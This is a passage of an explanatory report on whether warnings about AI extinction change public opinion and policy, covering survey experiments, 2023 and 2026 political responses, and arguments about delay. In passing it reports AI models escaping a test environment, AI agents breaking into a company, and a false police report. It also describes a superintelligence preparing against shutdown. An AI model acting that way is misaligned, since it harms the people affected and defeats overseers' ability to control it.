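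People have argued for decades about whether to use fear at all. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a recent round of the debate, in which critics argued that fear makes people defensive and very rarely works. The critics rely mainly on studies of behaviour, which are scarcer and less encouraging than studies of other outcomes. A 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found an effect on behaviour of 0.11 across eight comparisons, too small to distinguish from zero.

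### What extinction headlines change

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI warnings discussed here. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read no headlines, and each of the other groups read five, with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity, its current harms, or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing the same across topics.

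The extinction headlines probably raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, but only slightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 points. That is a smaller rise relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

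Even people who had just read five headlines about extinction rated it less likely than present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. But the question covered only "the next ten years", so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2060 would have given a low rating. The low ratings therefore don't show that people dismissed the danger altogether.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns for more public attention to the subject, reported much larger changes in April 2023. It showed 350 Americans one of seven real news items, with 50 people per item. Before and after, participants named the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century and rated their concern from 0 to 10. After reading an article in *The Economist*, 52% gave AI more prominence in their answers. The figure was 48% for items from CNN and CNBC and for Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay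 in *Time*, and about 30% for two items from Fox News. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points.

These numbers are probably too high. There was no control group, and participants who answer the same question again after reading about AI can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. With 50 people per item, the difference between 52% and 48% is two people. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more, since over 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time* and only about 58% trusted Fox. That would fit the idea that people discount warnings they find hard to believe, but the items also differed in content. To its credit, the Observatory published a poor result for an article that its own director, Otto Barten, wrote with Yampolskiy. The article raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by about 4 points, while Yudkowsky's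 raised it by 11.

The before-and-after comparison also missed the effect of ChatGPT and the news about it, which the Observatory's other figures captured. Before reading anything, 12.3% of the April participants named AI as a likely cause of extinction, nearly double the 6.9% in a similar study the previous December.

### Fear, hope and regulation

Those results don't cover support for precautions, which a master's student at Oxford tested directly in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. Most participants read one of three articles explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article described only the dangers, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The remaining participants were a control group.

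The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is roughly 27 people compared with 6. Readers also found this article less credible than the others, which limited the increase.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased support slightly more than the others, but the differences among the three could be due to chance, so they don't show that hope wins more support than fear. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by convincing readers that regulation could work, as research on efficacy would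 predict.

The frightening article, by contrast, did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. This makes sense, because readers who have just learned that experts are making good progress have less reason to stop development. Campaigners may therefore need to write different articles depending on whether they want an agency or a ban.

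The student wrote all three articles, so something other than their emotional tone could explain the differences. The student also described the dissertation as highly imperfect because it tested too many things at once. The results on regulation and the pause need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

### Why jobs and children did better than extinction

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about which warnings would make them act. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.

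Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed closely by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of inequality and mental health, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But it produces only a ranking. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 9% of readers to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 5%. The extinction message would lose nearly every comparison, yet it would still be worth printing. Trippenbach and colleagues call extinction messages "ineffective", but to show that, they would have needed a group that read no message. They also asked people what they would do but did not check whether anyone did it.

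In the focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A theme like jobs can therefore come first in a survey about taking action without leading to much political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction did badly because people avoid thinking about death, see no link to their own lives, and mostly underestimate exponential growth. The last reason matters most for near dates. An ability that doubles every six months grows 256-fold in four years. Someone who expects the same gain in every half-year as in the first would predict only a ninefold increase, so a warning about 2030 would sound absurd to them.

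They admit that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. The claim about death looks the weakest, because 89 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis involved messages that mentioned death, and those messages were not reliably worse. There is slightly better support for the idea that people respond to threats close to their own lives. In a 1965 study by Powell, included in that meta-analysis, a message about a threat to the listener's family changed attitudes a great deal (0.84), while one about a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01). But each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, and a message about a threat to the listener personally had a negative effect.

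### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* and asks why we should not care about both kinds of risk. A committee of the British House of Lords later thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and argues that rich countries have chosen which danger counts as the most important, while people in poorer countries already suffer from others, such as the misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

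The argument depends on a trade-off. A newspaper has one front page and a minister has limited time, so a story about extinction must replace something, but that could be a story about football rather than one about biased algorithms. A reader who becomes interested in AI because of Coxon might also read about deepfakes.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. In their first experiment, extinction headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points out of 5. The only sign of distraction came in the second, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. The third experiment repeated the question with more people and found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. The average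 of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so if there is any distraction, it is slight. Hoes told the University of Zurich that people who discuss long-term risks don't automatically lose sight of present ones.

That is a fair summary of how five headlines affect one reader. But participants could rate both dangers highly, since the scales did not make them choose. The researchers also chose which headlines everybody saw, a decision editors make in ordinary life. The experiment therefore can't detect cases where a newspaper never commissions a story about a wrongly refused loan because its technology reporter is writing about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

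Funding in 2023 gives the distraction argument little support. In August of that year, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Nobody knows what these foundations would have given if the extinction warnings had received less attention, and the warnings may have made all AI causes easier to fund.

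Distraction from present harms is more plausible in government agendas. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said this was because other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Even if they were, prime ministers spend less time on subjects they leave to other bodies. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered both catastrophic dangers and present harms.

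Whether two dangers compete also depends on the remedy. Independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and tests before release could guard against both biased software and a future AI takeover. A ban on training more capable models would not help someone unfairly refused a loan by an existing program. The distraction argument is strongest against people who want the most drastic precautions, because their proposals overlap least with everyone else's.

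### Why the results seem to conflict

Read quickly, these studies disagree about whether extinction warnings work. They mostly measured different things.

| Study | People | Comparison | Result for extinction warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | 350 | Same people before reading | More awareness and concern |
| Fear and hope articles | 1,200 | Control group | Higher perceived risk, more support for regulation |
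| Hoes and Gilardi, 2024 | 10,800 | People who read no headlines | AI seems more able to cause catastrophe |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025 | 1,063 | Messages on other themes | Least likely to prompt action |

A message can easily raise concern compared with no message and still rank last when compared with messages about jobs and children. Outcomes further down the table are also harder to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear affects how people process information and what they think more than what they intend or do. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and adding fear to a leaflet-style presentation about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine.

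A warning's effect can shrink as it passes from attitudes to intentions to behaviour. The review cites a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes and intentions. If a warning shifts attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations and affects intentions only through attitudes, intentions shift by about 0.19 (0.3 × 0.64). If the correlation between intentions and behaviour is 0.5, behaviour shifts by about 0.1. An experiment would need thousands of people to detect a shift that small, so a warning could change what some people do even if none of these studies found an effect.

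The four AI studies also don't show whether effects last, because researchers questioned people straight after they had read something and did not contact them again weeks later. In health research, the effects of fear don't always fade quickly. Tannenbaum and colleagues found average effects of 0.35 and 0.46 in samples measured more than two weeks later, depending on whether the message had mentioned death. But someone who reads a leaflet about tetanus can get vaccinated that week, whereas a supporter of AI regulation may have to stay interested for years.

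Some of the researchers also want the public to be worried. The Existential Risk Observatory promotes coverage of extinction and found that such coverage works. Two of the four people behind the 2025 survey work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. It isn't obvious which result the survey team would have preferred. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they advise against using those warnings on other people. However, they already favoured a strategy based on everyday harms before they tested the messages, and the Seismic Foundation had published research supporting that strategy earlier in 2025. Hoes and Gilardi registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

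### Did September 2026 change the answer?

By November 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues published their paper, three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" had risen briefly after hundreds of scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, but they stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news of a lawsuit against OpenAI raised interest in regulation more than the statement had. Newspapers reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, were suing the company.

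Ten months later, Coxon's thread drew a huge audience. The 2025 paper's conclusion that warnings about diffuse or long-term threats "struggle to capture attention" is therefore no longer believable as a general rule about extinction warnings. Concern about AI also appeared to rise in surveys taken that month, although some of the rise began earlier.

The paper made a claim about attention, but its main conclusion was that extinction doesn't mobilise people, and viewing a post, reposting it or telling a pollster you're worried takes little effort. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest better measures, such as donations to campaign groups and the number of people who join them. We also can't tell from view counts whether messages about extinction have become more persuasive than those about jobs and children. All three themes could have become more persuasive in the autumn of 2026 and kept the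 same order. Repeating the October 2025 survey with the same 18 messages would settle that.

The events of September may even have supported their explanation of why people were unmoved, while weakening their advice. They argued that extinction didn't move people because it resembled nothing people had experienced. By the time Coxon resigned, AI agents had broken into a real company, and the warning came from a named 27-year-old who had given up valuable shares. The danger had become more concrete but no less extreme. If that is why people listened, campaigners can warn about both extinction and everyday harms, but they need real incidents to point to.

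The alternative that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend also has a risk. They hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to audits, safety tests and liability rules that also guard against a takeover, much as separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They concede that it might instead lead to age limits for chatbots, which would not help prevent a takeover, and that the public would then consider the problem solved.

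Precautions may not require a mass movement. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that officials and organised interests largely decide policy on issues that the public ranks low. A warning that persuades few voters could still succeed if it persuades enough legislators or the heads of a few laboratories. None of these experiments included either group.

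## What did governments and companies do after the warnings?

Legislators and company heads faced two large waves of extinction warnings, in 2023 and 2026. Both times they said a great deal, and separating their actions from their statements takes some care.

### 2023: a summit but no pause

The open letter of March 2023 called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. No government imposed one, and the companies kept working. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. But he also criticised the letter, so he was probably describing a schedule OpenAI already had.

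Governments did more than companies. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models. President Biden's executive order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

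Britain was already acting on AI before the statement appeared, so the summit's later date doesn't show that the statement caused it. Sunak's government had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement. ChatGPT had also given governments economic reasons to care about AI. The warnings probably explain the summit's focus on catastrophe better than they explain Britain's decision to hold it.

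### Congress in September 2026

The second wave began with a July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked the American government to support pacing development. Lichtenberg notes that they wrote it after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, so the letter was partly a response to that incident. It had little visible effect on Congress, and on 12 August Salon published *Bernie Sanders' AI warnings are being ignored in the Senate* (2026).

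Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. Within about 48 hours, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg explains the change with policy analyst Joseph Overton's idea that politicians can safely hold only a limited range of positions, the "Overton window", which shifts as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe.

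*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, demanded urgent action in the first three days but did not agree on what it should be. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

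The House had four working days left before the November elections, and some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting a broader one. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one measure before the election, a "relatively toothless" bill on AI's electricity costs.

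State governors acted more quickly. On 18 September, Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Four days later, Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Both were possible candidates for president in 2028.

### Where the bills stood in December

The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would halt work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy those systems. Some violations could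 bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present course.

By early December neither this bill nor Lieu's had become law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches still waiting in committee. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

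The new Congress may be more willing to act, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". But Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue. Both could be right, since a fight over a local data centre can decide votes in one town without appearing in the national news. Either way, voters did not clearly ask for a ban on superintelligence.

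AI safety became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to ask for a "day-one plan" on AI. He suggested outside testing of AI models and said the Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied within days with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

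Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If President Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need 67 votes, including eleven Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he still opposed regulation in September. A committee is the most likely early result because Congress can set one up without his signature.

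### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails.

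The 2023 letter called for a pause more than four times as long as this six-week delay, and at every laboratory at once. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. These judgements are compatible, because a company that pauses while its competitors keep going can lose six weeks to them without slowing the industry as a whole by much. Still, a leading laboratory had delayed its own training run and said that safety was the reason, which is more than the 2023 letter achieved.

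Amodei also wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If that is accurate, several other explanations remain. Amodei may have been responding to Coxon, with whom he had largely agreed on CNN, or to the July letter, which had asked for this kind of pacing and which some of Anthropic's co-founders had signed. He may also have decided that the next model was too valuable to train behind weak security. A reputation for caution could also have been useful to Anthropic, which had filed for a stock market listing that year.

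### How much of this did the warnings cause?

At least three other things were pushing politicians towards action in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and reports of similar incidents followed. People were also angry about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Many also feared for their jobs. Hickenlooper's letter mentions young people's careers, energy bills and farmers' water before the experts' warnings of catastrophe.

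One test is whether a proposal already existed when Coxon posted his thread. Another is whether it would deal with the danger he described.

| Step | Public before 8 September? | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan House draft | Yes, in June | A national framework that overrides state AI laws for three years |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, in outline | Superintelligence |
| Newsom's order | No, but the law behind it was | Oversight of AI companies |
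| Hickenlooper's possible ban on self-improvement | No | AI that outgrows human control |
| Van Hollen's plan | No | Hacking, accountability and costs |
| Anthropic's delay | No | Theft of the model, and alignment |

The House draft came from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats had introduced several other AI bills by then, and PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) attributes those bills to pressure from voters worried about their communities.

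Coxon can't have inspired the Sanders–Casar bill either, because Sanders and Casar announced it the week before he resigned, as Common Dreams reports. Earlier warnings may well have influenced Sanders, who pointed to what "the very people building this technology" say. Data for Progress, a polling firm, found that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans. It published the poll the day after Coxon's thread, the most famous warning of the year, so it must have done most or all of the interviews before the thread appeared.

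Hickenlooper's suggestion about self-improvement is better evidence that the warnings mattered. A ban on AI that builds its own successors closely fits the fears that Coxon and his colleagues described. It would not lower electricity bills, and it is an odd response to a hacking incident. Van Hollen's plan fits the incidents better, and he cited recent hacking and cyber disruption to justify it.

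The speed of the September response is also hard to explain without Coxon. Dozens of members of Congress spoke up within three days of his thread, although the break-in was already weeks old and anger over data centres had been building since February. The break-in also got new attention, and by 11 September senators from both parties were questioning OpenAI about it, as WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) mentions. Some lawmakers who disbelieved Coxon also supported action. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility, but still supported a special committee on AI.

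In 2023, governments held a summit after widely read warnings, although no AI agents had attacked anyone and hardly anyone was protesting against data centres. By August 2026, AI agents had carried out an attack and many people were protesting, but no warning had yet reached 100 million people, and the Senate did little that month. This comparison suggests that a famous warning speeds up the official response, but the evidence is thin, partly because Congress is usually away for much of August.

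It may also be a mistake to ask which cause was the real one. Suppose a bill needs ten more votes in the Senate, and the warnings, the hacking and the data centres each win over a different five senators. The bill passes with five votes to spare. It would still have passed if any one of the three causes had been missing, but no single cause would have been enough.

Better evidence could come from several places:

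- **Letters from voters.** Congressional offices keep track of what people write to them about. If the warnings mattered most, messages about extinction should have jumped after 8 September, while messages about electricity rose steadily.
- **Votes in the new Congress.** If anger about data centres is behind the support for AI safety laws, that support should be strongest among members with a disputed project in their district.
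- **Differences between companies.** The July break-in involved OpenAI's agents, whereas Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Anthropic announced the delay. That slightly favours the warning as the cause. But Anthropic's models had caused incidents of their own by then, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.
- **Internal records.** Dated emails or board minutes would show when Anthropic first considered a delay and what reasons people gave for it.

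A lawsuit might make some of those records public. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California, asking for a court order rather than money. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with the July break-in rather than a forecast, and goes on to an Australian health database and vote counts in Georgia. We can infer little from this about what worried the nonprofits most, because a court cares more about what a company has already done than about what its employees think might happen by 2030.

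### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Warnings could also provoke violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police accused a man from Texas, who had checked into a hotel in the city four days earlier. In June they were trying to identify a suspected accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the hotel on his behalf, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

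On 8 July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, where a court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. New details about the man's mental health emerged on the same day, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). So three months after the attack, no court had decided whether he did it or why. An attack on the head of an AI company could come from fear of extinction, anger about jobs, a personal fixation, illness, or a mixture of these. Earlier warnings could have contributed, but Coxon's thread can't have, because he posted it five months after the attack.

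Even after a clear confession, blame would be hard to assign. If one reader in ten million reacts to a warning with violence, a warning that reaches 100 million people will produce about ten violent readers. No experiment with a few thousand participants could detect a reaction that rare, so the reassuring average results from research on fear appeals don't apply. The same is true of any frightening news that reaches enough people, including accurate reports about wars or epidemics. This risk is a good reason for people who issue warnings to reject violence explicitly and avoid presenting particular executives as murderers, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about a danger they believe is real.

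### Alarm with nothing to do

A much more common harm is that readers become frightened and can't do anything about the danger. No reader could bring about the ban that Coxon suggested, and the House was about to leave Washington for six weeks. If research on fear appeals is a guide, some people in this position will dismiss the warning.

Readers could respond to the warnings by voting in November 2026, and in at least one district they had a clear choice. William Lawrence, the Democratic candidate for a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause on both AI models and data centres. He argued that even a 5% chance of a disaster such as an engineered plague was too great. He named no year, and his argument didn't depend on one.

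People who warn about AI have also begun to propose remedies. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, wants an "FDA for AI", according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors went further with a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, described in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies would publish everything about their models except the weights so that outsiders could check their work.

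Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend "what would actually be good", even if governments will probably ignore the plan. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that the people giving warnings have no solution. It helps frightened readers less, because they have even less influence over an agreement between the United States and China than over a bill in Congress.

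## Does a distant or uncertain date justify waiting?

Many of the precautions people proposed in 2026 could have begun years earlier. People often put them off because dangerous AI seemed decades or even centuries away.

The best-known reply compares AI with an alien visit. It comes from *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a May 2014 article by Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, people would probably not answer "OK, call us when you get here", but that this was more or less how people were treating AI.

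Warnings that compare AI to an alien arrival have since given shorter timelines. In Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as TIME describes it, the aliens email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an out-of-office reply. Fortune (2023) quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari as saying they would arrive in five years. In Jacob Coxon's version, from September 2026, they would arrive by the end of the decade, according to Jagran's Hindi news report *हम किसी एलियन को बुलावा दे रहे* (2026).

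The comparison with an announced alien arrival is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a danger only because it is decades off. But superintelligence is not certain to arrive, and people could build AI more slowly or not at all, whereas the aliens would come whatever people did.

Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that when to start work on a danger depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible* quotes him as forecasting superintelligence in about eighty years, so his case for starting early did not rely on a near date.

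### Time left and time needed

An example with invented numbers shows how delay can increase the risk. Suppose dangerous AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already, and safeguards take ten years to build. If people start now, the chance that the AI arrives before they finish is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. If they start in ten years, they finish in twenty, and the chance is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%.

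If dangerous AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is fifty years, but it could arrive much sooner. Planning a ten-year job around the average date would therefore be a mistake, even though fifty years sounds like plenty of time.

The example assumes that early work is as useful as later work. Early work may be less useful, since people can't easily make a technology safe before they know how it works. The table shows the chance of being unprepared under several assumptions.

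| Assumption | Start now | Start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Work is equally useful at any time | 18% | 33% |
| Work in the first ten years is half as useful | 26% | 33% |
| Work in the first ten years is useless | 33% | 33% |
| Better tools let those who start later finish in three years | 18% | 23% |
| The yearly chance is 0.01%, not 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Unless early work sends people in the wrong direction, the only possible advantage of waiting is lower cost, because people who start now can still use what they learn later. Waiting is clearly better if early work is useless, and probably better if the danger is centuries away and the precautions are expensive.

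Waiting can also be better when the danger is fairly close. Suppose one in ten cases of being unprepared ends in extinction. Starting now would then lower the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points, which in a world of eight billion people saves an average of 120 million lives. That would easily justify a research programme. But suppose an early start also means ten extra years of restrictions on AI, which hold back medical advances that would have saved 20 million people a year. The restrictions would then lead to 200 million deaths, more than the early start prevents on average, so it would be better to wait.

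Slowing AI as a precaution could conceivably lead to many deaths by delaying medical cures. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. More than 60 million people die each year.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted argument for waiting. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but evil AI was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He was still using the comparison in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

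Russell replied that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

This answers Ng's point about distance better than his point about productive work. His "hundreds of years" now looks far too long, since AI agents were attacking companies on their own initiative about a decade later. But Ng was partly right about the work. Amodei thinks slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to understand such behavior to learning human psychology from bacteria. He doesn't think all early work was wasted, though, as he had been studying AI's risks himself since 2016.

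Others treated a distant date as if it meant no danger. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% said in more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat, although he hadn't asked them about threats. Russell, who had himself answered "more than 25 years", and Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the same reasoning would let people ignore climate change.

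They also gave an example of how suddenly a distant technology can become a near one. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The case shows that an eminent expert's confidence is a poor reason to delay, though not that such surprises are common.

### Could people step in later?

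A more careful argument for waiting is that AI may become dangerous, but people will have chances to stop it. Scientific American argued that because AI had developed more slowly than predicted, there was time to build in checks at each stage. It quoted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and thought people would turn the computers off.

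*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints argument. In one version, a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and computer chips until machines ran the whole economy, so it couldn't kill them before then without endangering itself. People would have many opportunities to change course in the meantime. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a malevolent, tamperproof computer at all.

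Swoboda and colleagues think that intervening is much more likely to work before anyone builds superintelligence than afterwards. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and prepare for attempts to switch it off. Schmidt had become more worried by 2023, though mainly about people misusing AI.

The checkpoints argument therefore works best as a reason to prepare. A government can stop a dangerous training run only if it knows about the run and has the legal power and technical means to stop it. In the July 2026 letter, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, employees of AI companies said that the world "may need the option to buy time" but lacked the tools to slow the leading companies together. Without those tools, people could agree at a checkpoint that it was time to stop and be unable to do so.

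### How unlikely must a disaster be before people can ignore it?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. This argument doesn't depend on when the failure might happen. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth taking if the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. For the same cost, the probability needed to justify protecting eight billion people is about a billion times lower than for seven people.

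Seven people died when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. The engineers who gave the warning couldn't prove that this particular launch would fail, and Price argues that they shouldn't have had to.

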